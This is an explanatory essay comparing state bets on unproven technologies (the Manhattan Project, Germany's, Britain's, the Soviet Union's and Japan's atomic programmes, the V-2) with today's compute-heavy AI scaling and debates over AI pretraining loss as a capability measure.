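# When states bet heavily on scaling an unproven technology

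## What it means to bet on an unproven technology at scale

Governments sometimes commit very large sums to a technology before anyone has shown that it will work. One example is K-25, a uranium plant that cost about $500 million. The United States began building it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in June 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to make an atomic bomb. The plant had to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needed, from the much more common uranium-238. It used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a uranium gas against a porous barrier and the slightly lighter molecules pass through a little more readily. The barrier had to resist corrosion and have millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch, and nobody had yet made one that was good enough. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), records that a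 barrier for the plant still did not exist in late summer 1943. According to the Nuclear Museum, builders had finished a third of the plant before researchers found a solution. A year into construction, according to the National Park Service's *K-25 History Center*, the barrier problem still left it uncertain whether there would be enough uranium for even one bomb.

A heavy bet, such as K-25, is a state's commitment of resources far above ordinary research spending, made before the technology has worked at the intended scale. How far above is a matter of judgment. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme to gauge how large a state's crash programme for human-level AI might be. Each consumed about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in its peak year, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. By comparison,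 the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, shared among several countries. Levin and Maas put the rough threshold for a crash programme at 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Their two examples are both American programmes that succeeded, so 0.4 percent is better read as the top of the range than as a minimum. A smaller state can bet heavily by its own standards with much less.

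### Three ways of being unproven

A technology may be unproven because no one knows whether it can work in principle, whether it can be engineered at full scale, or whether it will be useful. The Manhattan Project includes an example of each.

The basic principle was still unproven for plutonium, the other material that could fuel a bomb. Making plutonium in quantity required a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and DuPont, the chemical company the army wanted as builder, pointed out that nobody knew whether such a reaction would work. On 1 December 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told DuPont to proceed with design and construction anyway. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the following afternoon, at a power of half a watt. Although the reaction was unproven when Groves gave the order, he had good grounds for confidence, since Fermi's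 calculations and earlier measurements indicated that the reaction would work.

Researchers demonstrated the principle of gaseous diffusion before they had solved the engineering needed to use it at full size. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, from the government's 1945 account of the project, they had separated the gases in a single-stage unit by the end of 1941 but had no barrier or pump that was entirely satisfactory for large-scale operation.

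Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's war research, wanted evidence that uranium research would help in a war that might come soon. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee told him that more money might yield radioactive material to drop on an enemy, a power source for ships, and, at some indeterminate date but certainly not before 1945, an enormously powerful bomb. The committee had no evidence that any of these would help in such a war. A second panel in July could promise no immediate applications. Even at the start of 1943, after construction had been approved, nobody knew whether a bomb would arrive in time to affect the war.

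A laboratory experiment can show cheaply whether a technology works in principle. Finding out whether it works at full size usually requires building it, or a pilot version of it. Whether it will be useful depends on other people, such as enemies, customers and rivals, and a programme can spend its whole budget without finding out.

### Scaling, parallel approaches and concurrency

Scaling means building the same kind of thing much larger, or in much greater number, and expecting performance to improve as a result. Gaseous diffusion is an unusually pure example. The two uranium gases have molecular weights of 349 and 352, so one pass through a barrier can multiply the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most the square root of 352/349, or about 1.004. Engineers therefore chained stages together, and early tests suggested that reaching 90 percent uranium-235 would take about 4,600 of them.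 Repetition could turn a tiny, well-understood effect into a large one, but engineers still lacked a usable barrier, and adding stages could not solve that problem.

When planners cannot tell which technical route will work, they can fund several at once. This parallel approach protects them against choosing the wrong route, but they also pay for the routes that fail. In May 1942 the scientists advising Bush had four processes for making bomb material and no clear front-runner, so they recommended pushing all four as fast as possible. One of them, the centrifuge, dropped out that November after repeated mechanical failures.

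Concurrency means saving time by building factories, sites or production lines before the design is finished. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* states that construction began before the process design was complete. The department's longer history describes the same practice across the Manhattan Project. Managers froze plant designs based on unfinished research and skipped the pilot plants, knowing that later findings would force changes. As a result, the production plants went through shutdowns and constant troubleshooting once they started up.

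None of these methods helps if the money comes too early. Levin and Maas borrow the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily it divides into pieces that many people can work on at once. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because no one could yet have identified the pieces.

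### Compute and scaling laws

Scaling is also the working assumption of modern AI. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. It learns by predicting the next fragment of text and adjusting those values to reduce its errors. Training requires chips, data centres and the electricity to run them, together known as compute. The image-recognition network that set off the present boom in 2012 ran on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom (MacKenzie, 2026, *AI's Scale*). Since the early 2010s, the computation used to train state-of-the-art models has grown four- to fivefold a year.

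Developers justify this growth with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and compute. To measure the error, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that came next. The "loss" is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. The loss is also the logarithm of perplexity, another common measure in this literature.

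In its simplest form, the law is a power law, L = A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past results. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same proportion. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, or ten years of fourfold annual growth. The returns are predictable but diminishing, and the predictions rest only on past measurements. MacKenzie calls the laws empirical generalisations, which may break down.

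So far the loss has kept falling. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) read it as confirmation that gains from pretraining have not levelled off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. However, these lines show loss against date, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. A finance ministry cannot use them to estimate how much improvement ten times as many chips would bring, because better training methods may account for much of the drop.

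A lower loss also doesn't indicate which abilities will come with it. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese press report on Pachocki's essay, lists the abilities that OpenAI observed at different losses. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively in written steps. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and models began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Researchers matched these abilities to losses afterwards, by looking at what each model could do. Pachocki expects models in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 to have new abilities that nobody yet has a test for.

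Loss also doesn't capture the effects of the second stage of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as an assistant should. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, though he grants that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage, when it learns to predict text. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a worse score, 137 against 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

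Two further measurements support this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a constant loss still rises about half as fast as the best such models improve overall (the 95 percent interval is 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's loss curve steepened. The comparison is loose, because the scores cover the whole industry and the loss curve covers one company, but it suggests that capability and loss can move separately for a long time. Neither measure shows what an ability is worth to a firm or a state.

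### Where AI is still unproven

At the end of 2026 there is no serious doubt that AI can, in principle, do a very wide range of intellectual work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published research about 20 percent of the time on a 2024 benchmark and saturated it fifteen months later, and that one model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. AI solutions to open mathematical problems are stronger evidence still. The engineering also works at the present scale, as anyone who uses these systems can confirm.

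Engineering at the next scale is less certain, especially how to control the models. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models, and Kaplan writes of continuing uncertainty about alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what its makers intend. The greatest uncertainty is whether the technology will be useful enough to justify the spending. MacKenzie, citing a bank's estimate of $7.8 trillion in worldwide AI investment between 2025 and 2030, sees a clear risk that much of it will be wasted. Levin and Maas assumed in 2020 that a programme the size of the Manhattan Project would be beyond private means, but companies have since made bets of about that size. A state that buys compute now has to ask how much security or growth its purchase adds beyond what companies are building anyway.

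### Judging a bet, and judging safety

The same two questions apply to the atomic bomb and to a national AI programme: which institutional features went with the decision to bet heavily, and what happened to safety when a rival seemed close? An institutional feature is a lasting property of how a state makes decisions and manages projects, such as who advises the leader, who controls the budget and who may stop work. For example, Vannevar Bush reported directly to President Roosevelt from June 1941.

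A state's bet on an unproven technology can be measured by how much it spends, relative to its economy and to ordinary research budgets, and by how much remained unproven when it committed the money. The date of commitment can be hard to fix. The Department of Energy's historians conclude that no single decision created the American bomb project. The government's first outlay was $6,000, in February 1940. In October 1941 Roosevelt still confined Vannevar Bush to research and development, and Roosevelt did not approve full-scale plants until 28 December 1942. Scientists had achieved the first controlled chain reaction only 26 days earlier, and the barrier needed to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion did not yet exist.

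Safety attention is the money, staff, time and authority to halt work that a programme devotes to preventing harm. In November 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientific committee learned that Arthur Compton was building the experimental reactor in the middle of Chicago, and that he had told neither the committee nor Groves. Groves and a group of senior physicists spent several days reviewing the danger, concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, and let the experiment go ahead. The reviewers were well qualified and could have stopped the work, but the review came late and was short. The safe outcome does not show how much attention safety received. A halt counts as safety attention only if its purpose is to prevent harm. Groves's shutdown of a uranium separator in December 1943 does not count, because he ordered it when failed magnets were reducing output.

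A race is a contest in which at least one side believes that arriving first matters greatly, even if the other side is not competing. In 1942, American officials feared that Germany was ahead of them, and this fear shaped their choices whether or not it was correct.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Minutes and memoranda show what officials knew and feared at the time, though some of their writers were also trying to win an argument. Comparing countries that had access to the same science helps separate the effects of institutions from those of physics. Statistics on large projects give rates of failure and overrun, though mostly for ones more ordinary than building an atomic bomb. Accident inquiries trace how pressure reached the people doing the work, but they begin only after something has gone wrong. Mathematical models and laboratory experiments can isolate the effect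 of a competitor, but they leave out most features of a real ministry. Today's AI programmes are the most relevant cases, and their outcomes are unknown.

The record of such bets is skewed by selection, because people remember famous successes and forget the proposals that states refused. Even Levin and Maas's careful argument has this problem. To support the view that large-scale engineering could at some point deliver human-level AI, they name the most comparable precedents: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, a gravitational-wave observatory, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider. All five succeeded. A footnote mentions, as a misjudgment, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing machine intelligence. Levin and Maas add that even if nine attempts in ten were premature, the tenth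 would deserve attention. That is a fair reason to prepare for such an attempt, but it doesn't help us estimate how often one works.

The same bias can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause of success. Suppose that twenty governments consider a bet, ten go ahead and three succeed, and that all three had a scientist with direct access to the head of government. If fifteen of the other seventeen also had such a scientist, that access explains very little, but someone who studied only the three successes could mistake it for the cause. Declined bets, in which a state considered a heavy bet and then refused, postponed or cancelled it, are therefore as informative as the bets themselves. They are also harder to find, because they leave no plant or former staff, and often few records.

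## The decisions on the atomic bomb in five countries, 1939 to 1945

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all looked into building an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but only the United States built one before the war ended. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the five programmes as something of a natural experiment, because several governments faced the same problem. Much of the physics was in scientific journals by the spring of 1939. The states differed in their money and materials, the mistakes their scientists made, and those scientists' access to people who could pay for a bomb.

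### Two routes to a bomb

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus when a neutron strikes it. Otto Hahn discovered it in uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Each split releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction, along with two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. If one of these neutrons does so on average, the chain reaction sustains itself, and if more than one does, it grows exponentially. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements showing that uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

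Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. A uranium bomb therefore requires extracting the other 0.7 percent, uranium-235. The two forms, or isotopes, are chemically identical, so a separation plant has to exploit their slight difference in mass.

The plutonium route uses a nuclear reactor, which physicists then called a pile. Lumps of natural uranium sit in a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons. Slow neutrons are so likely to split uranium-235 that a chain reaction can run without separating the uranium-235 first. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. According to Ord, American physicists worked this out on paper in May 1940, German physicists in July 1940 and British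 ones in early 1941. The Soviets learned it from their spies in 1943.

### The American decision

Six weeks into the war, on 11 October 1939, the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Roosevelt a letter about the possibility of atomic bombs. Two refugee physicists, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, had got Albert Einstein to sign it. Roosevelt had an aide help set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) shows how small the early funding was. Naval officers had given Columbia University $1,500 in March 1939, after Enrico Fermi explained chain reactions to them, and the new committee obtained $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. Its budget rose to $140,000 in the summer of 1940, when it came under Vannevar Bush's new research agency.

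At that point physicists had only just confirmed that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. They didn't know whether a chain reaction would run in natural uranium. The Americans had no workable idea for a bomb, because they were still thinking about slow neutrons.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, supplied the missing argument in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They pointed out that each step of a slow-neutron reaction takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for the hot uranium to burst its container and fly apart, so the explosion would be no stronger than an ordinary one. But in nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could drive the reaction, and each step would take a few billionths of a second.

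They then estimated the critical mass, the amount at which the reaction produces surplus neutrons just as fast as they escape through the surface. A neutron's average path before it hits a nucleus is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area of one nucleus. Nobody had measured σ for fast neutrons in uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gives a path of 2.6 centimetres. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that, or 2.1 centimetres, and a mass of 600 grams. Because mass rises with the cube of the radius, halving σ would have made the estimated mass eight times larger. According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), the estimate was far too low but the analysis was fundamentally sound.

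The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practicable and recommended giving it the highest priority (MAUD Committee, 1941). The members expected a bomb to need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and to explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant making a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost about £5 million, and they expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944. They acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since less than a critical mass of uranium-235 is quite stable. They wanted to start planning a factory at once but delay the largest spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model. They also thought that any capable physicist, including a German one, would think of the same approach.

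Accounts differ on how this report changed American policy. In Ord's account, Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and campaigned with him in Washington. But Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Bush and his deputy, James Conant, received a draft from their London office in July, within days of a disappointing American review. The two men who mattered most therefore already had the argument when Oliphant arrived. His visit probably did more to turn American physicists into advocates than to inform their superiors.

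Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president restricted policy on the subject to a group of six, including himself, and authorised Bush to find out whether a bomb could be made and at what cost. Bush asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, under the physicist Arthur Compton, for an independent assessment, without giving it the British MAUD report. The committee's report, dated 6 November, considered the probability of success and the expected destruction, among other things (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The committee thought that an all-out effort might produce bombs in significant quantity within three or four years, at a cost of roughly $80 million to $130 million. Hiroshima was bombed three years and nine months after the report, but the cost was more than ten times the estimate.

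The committee had left out plutonium, so on 6 December, the day before Pearl Harbor, Bush gave Compton responsibility for reactors. Compton promised a chain reaction by October 1942 and usable quantities of plutonium by the end of 1944, and missed both dates by only about two months. When Bush reported in March 1942 that work was going at full speed, Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". The army took over the financing that June. On 17 September 1942 it put Leslie Groves in charge because his predecessor was moving too slowly. Groves had been overseeing all army construction in the United States and knew which contractors could build large plants. The project also received a priority rating of AA-1 that month. Ord dates the period of major commitment from September 1942, more than two months before the first controlled chain reaction.

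### Paying for every route at once

By Ord's count, the programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Contracts between the autumn of 1940 and Pearl Harbor came to about $300,000, so the programme must have spent nearly all of the $15 million in 1942. It spent 51 percent of the total in 1944.

Spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP, the share that Levin and Maas also used. Ord gives 0.05 percent in one place, but his detailed figures support the higher share. They put the whole programme at about 0.75 percent of a year's GDP, and half of that is a little under 0.4 percent. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, also puts the peak at 0.4 percent of GDP, and at 1 percent of federal spending. Stine's total is higher, at $2.2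 billion, because she counts through 1946. She compares it with an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

Most of this money bought factories. The shares below, from Ord, run to the end of 1945.

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25, gaseous diffusion | 26% |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 24% |
| Oak Ridge: S-50, thermal diffusion | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: X-10, trial plutonium reactor | 1% |
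| Oak Ridge: other | 8% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Air force bombers and training | 4% |

About two thirds of the project's spending went on construction and one third on operation. All the scientific work, including Los Alamos, took 8 percent. Employment peaked in June 1944 at just over 125,000, almost one in a thousand people in the country. Because many workers soon left, about half a million people worked on the project at some time.

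The table also shows the parallel approach in practice. The advice of May 1942 to push every promising process led to two enormous plants at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium in different ways. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, while Y-12 fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Hanford made plutonium, a different explosive. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs, so in hindsight the government could have saved most of its money by backing plutonium alone.

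Nobody could have known that in 1942, and plutonium came close to failing. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early. Bomb designers had planned to fire one piece of material into another, as in a gun, but this was too slow for plutonium, so they had to develop implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Ord suspects that the Americans might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the problem. If implosion had failed, they would still have had a usable uranium bomb. The two routes finished within three days of each other.

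Running several routes also let the engineers combine them. Late in the war they found that each separation process worked best at a different level of enrichment, so they connected the plants in series. Thermal diffusion, which relies on a temperature difference between two surfaces, could not make weapons-grade uranium but was efficient as a first step. The approach did not, however, produce a working centrifuge during the war. Small teams made centrifuges work afterward with fairly minor changes, and centrifuges became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled too early on one basic design.

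The programme could absorb such waste because it cost only about as much as nine days of American war spending. It also faced little outside scrutiny. According to Stine, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it.

### Britain: an early case and no plant

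British scientists were ahead of the Americans in 1941 and had no trouble getting a hearing, but the scale of the project was a problem for them. The MAUD Committee was already short of scientists, and it left open which side of the Atlantic the separation plant should be built on. Britain eventually joined the American programme and built no full-size plant of its own during the war.

The £5 million estimate made the decision look easier than it was. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that Oak Ridge produced about 165 kilograms of enriched uranium between mid-August and the end of 1945. That is a little over a kilogram a day, roughly what the British plant was meant to produce. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, some 60 times the British estimate at the wartime exchange rate. That total covered several rival processes, but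 K-25 alone cost about 25 times the British estimate. The British had also underestimated the uranium needed for each bomb. Frisch and Peierls had suggested about 1 kilogram and the MAUD Committee 11, while the roughly 70 kilograms that Oak Ridge had made by mid-August 1945 was enough for one bomb. If Britain had gone ahead alone on the basis of its own report, it would have discovered these errors with the plant only partly built.

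### Germany's decision of 1942

Germany started early and had powerful sponsors. In April 1939 two groups of physicists wrote separately about nuclear energy, one to the education ministry and the other to the War Office. Within days of the outbreak of war, the Army Ordnance Office had taken control of the research. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005) uses papers returned from Russian archives to show how much the army soon knew. The army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and made its own physicist, Kurt Diebner, the director. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist, reported that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than existing ones. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested plutonium as another route to an explosive. The German army thus had both ideas on file at a time when the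 American programme was running on $140,000.

The German army began to withdraw from uranium work in the winter of 1941, when its advance stalled outside Moscow. On 5 December its research chief, Erich Schumann, told the institutes that uranium work could be justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". The next day in Washington, Bush widened the American programme to include reactors. The German army decided that month to cut its funding for uranium research and, after a formal review in February 1942, handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. According to Walker's later book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the review made clear that Germany could not build atomic bombs in time to affect the war.

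In early June 1942 Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a group of senior officers. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as decisive. The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* holds that it only confirmed an earlier decision, which fits the dates better. The meeting still mattered, because Speer had the power to reverse the army's decision and was looking for new weapons. Heisenberg told him that a bomb was possible in principle but not in the time available, and asked for modest funds. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large reactor. Popp and colleagues put the cost of the wartime nuclear programme at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

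Many historians have blamed a technical error. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it would not work as a moderator, which left the Germans dependent on scarce heavy water. Ord and Reed both give this account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reworks the measurements and finds that Bothe was badly wrong about carbon itself, but that the graphite he tested was barely within the limit for a reactor. A colleague of Heisenberg's had calculated that limit as 7.8 millibarns (a millibarn is a unit of target area). Bothe's figure for carbon was 7.5, give or take 1, when the true value is about 3.2. The corrected value for his sample of Siemens graphite, the purest that Germany made in quantity, is 7.7. The sample absorbed more than pure carbon because it contained boron,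 which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The Siemens graphite contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, and the best American graphite 1.4.

The Americans nearly reached the same conclusion. Within two weeks of Bothe's test, Fermi burned a sample of graphite from the Speer Carbon Company, measured the ash and also found less boron than he expected. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping during the burning, and the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle made much the same suggestion that April. A physicist at National Carbon, a larger manufacturer that had analysed the same graphite for impurities, dismissed Szilard's idea. The American breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visited Speer, a small Pennsylvania firm that made graphite from an unusually pure local petroleum coke. They had the firm leave out other materials that introduced impurities, and in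 May 1942 a test pile of the new graphite reached 0.995 on a scale where 1 means that each generation of neutrons fully replaces itself. The government then commandeered National Carbon's production, and the company raised its furnace temperatures and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap.

Germany lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and needed its own coke for steel. The army's reviewers knew about the boron by February 1942 and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied purer graphite if anyone had asked, and Heisenberg replied that the authorities had not been interested enough. Park and colleagues doubt that asking would have helped, because the heat treatment Siemens later used does not remove boron. If they are right, a shortage of materials explains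 what happened with graphite better than "technical error" does.

The Germans made a more serious omission in the theory of the bomb. Popp and colleagues find that German scientists never produced an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls calculation and that nobody in authority asked them for one. On this view, Germany never began a bomb programme. Walker argues that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, and that whether they "tried" depends on what trying means. Both sides agree that the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

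It is less clear whether Germany could have built a bomb. Popp and colleagues consider a uranium bomb out of reach. They think Germany would have had only a minor chance of building a few plutonium bombs, and only if it had started a coordinated effort by about mid-1940. Oak Ridge's cost supports their view of the uranium bomb better than its electricity consumption does. The site cost the equivalent of about 3 billion marks, one and a half times as much as the V-2, but the electricity it used, close to 1 percent of American output, would have been only about 3 percent of Germany's. Groves worried that Germany might speed up plutonium production by using forced labour and skipping safety precautions.

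German physicists had an army sponsor from 1939 and a hearing with the armaments minister in 1942, so lack of access to the government explains very little about Germany's decision. But the programme was divided between Diebner's group and Heisenberg's, and no one in a position like Bush's gave the government an independent estimate of what a bomb would take.

### The Soviet Union and Japan

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939 but gave it much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. By 1943 the work had recovered to what Ord calls a moderate level of commitment, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. One obstacle was a shortage of uranium, since the country had only a couple of tonnes and a graphite reactor needed about 50.

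Soviet physicists made a technical error in reactor design. They had measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940, but they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which cannot sustain a chain reaction without enriched uranium. They therefore concluded that reactors were out of reach. Fermi and Szilard had seen in July 1939 that separate lumps of uranium work better. The Soviets corrected the error only in 1943, after learning through espionage that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. They were still short of material. According to the head of their programme, uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

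Japan made a moderate commitment in 1941, with about 100 researchers. That was more than the Soviet programme had in 1943, but Japan, like the Soviet Union, was short of uranium. The shortage would have stopped a large programme however well connected its physicists were, so the Japanese case provides little evidence about how much political access mattered.

### Feasibility as a secret

The Soviet government scaled up its programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Ord takes this as evidence that one of the most valuable secrets of the Manhattan Project was that a bomb could be built. He compares the earlier position of governments to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only a high enough bid wins anything. If a government thinks a given sum will give it a one in ten chance of getting a bomb, the bomb must be worth more than ten times that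 sum to justify the spending. Once another country has exploded one, the chance is much closer to certainty, so a bomb worth far less would justify the same spending.

The MAUD Committee had warned that no small test could show whether an atomic bomb would work, and the bombing of Hiroshima proved to everyone that it did. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) recounts that Heisenberg, then interned in England, at first could not believe that the Americans had used a nuclear weapon. Despite the secrecy, the Soviets had guessed as early as 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists were disappearing from the journals.

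The Soviet surge after Hiroshima is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bombing both proved that a bomb was possible and showed that a rival had one. Soviet spies had also been reporting on the American work for years. The Soviet government might have scaled up out of fear alone, even if it had never doubted the physics.

### What can be learned from five cases in one war

The five decisions were not independent, since the American decision drew on British work and the Soviet decision drew on British and American work through espionage. Only the United States built a bomb by 1945. It also had the largest economy, factories beyond the reach of enemy bombers, an influx of refugee physicists, a huge petroleum industry and a science adviser who reported directly to the president. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages, and any of them could be mistaken for the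 cause of the American success.

The comparison is better at ruling out simple explanations than at establishing the right one. Early access to power was not enough to produce a bomb. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in 1939 but produced little for two years, and the German army's early sponsorship led to no bomb. Being first to work out the two routes to a bomb on paper was not enough either. Scientists made mistakes in every programme that left a good record, including the successful one, but the programmes differed in whether someone had the means and the motive to keep checking.

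Compton's committee told Roosevelt in 1941 that bombs would take three or four years. Heisenberg recalled after the war, in an account published by Stadt Haigerloch, that the German physicists could honestly tell their government a bomb would take about five. He had reasons to present his advice as candid, and his figure may simplify what he said at the time. The two forecasts are close, but the governments responded in opposite ways. American leaders thought that a weapon arriving in 1944 or 1945 could still matter. The German army, already short of steel and coal, wanted results sooner.

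All five decisions were also made during a total war. Roosevelt could commit 0.4 percent of GDP in secret because military spending was already enormous and Congress was willing not to ask about it. A peacetime government would have had to defend a first estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 15, and the wartime record has no example of that.

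## The decisions on long-range rockets and the Moon landing

When the German army gave up on uranium in 1942, it was already spending heavily on another unproven weapon, the V-2. This was the first long-range ballistic missile, a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts to its target like a shell. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union built ballistic missiles with intercontinental range, and then larger rockets meant to reach the Moon. They made these later bets in peacetime, when they had to weigh rockets against other spending.

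### The V-2: how an army office won priority

Karl Becker, an artillery specialist in the German army's ordnance office, began studying rockets in 1929–30. He had worked on the Paris Gun, the giant cannon that shelled Paris in 1918, and wanted a weapon to outdo it. In 1936 Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket programme under Becker, set the requirement for the V-2, and the generals who approved it were also artillery officers. The rocket was to carry a one-ton warhead 270 kilometres, a hundred times the gun's payload and twice its range.

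Michael Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* uses the army's files to trace how the programme got its resources. The army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, twice backed the programme without consulting Hitler. In November 1938 he ordered a missile factory at Peenemünde, the test centre on the Baltic, almost four years before a V-2 flew successfully. On 5 September 1939, days after the war began, he signed an order, apparently drafted by Dornberger, to push the project forward by all possible means. In return he wanted the missile ready by September 1941 instead of 1943.

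That November, during an ammunition shortage, Hitler cut Peenemünde's steel quota from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000. Dornberger protested that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all developing long-range rockets and that Germany must not lose its lead. He had almost no evidence that they were. News about the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had stopped in 1938, and Dornberger took the silence as a sign of secret military work. The Soviets correctly drew the same inference about the American atomic bomb.

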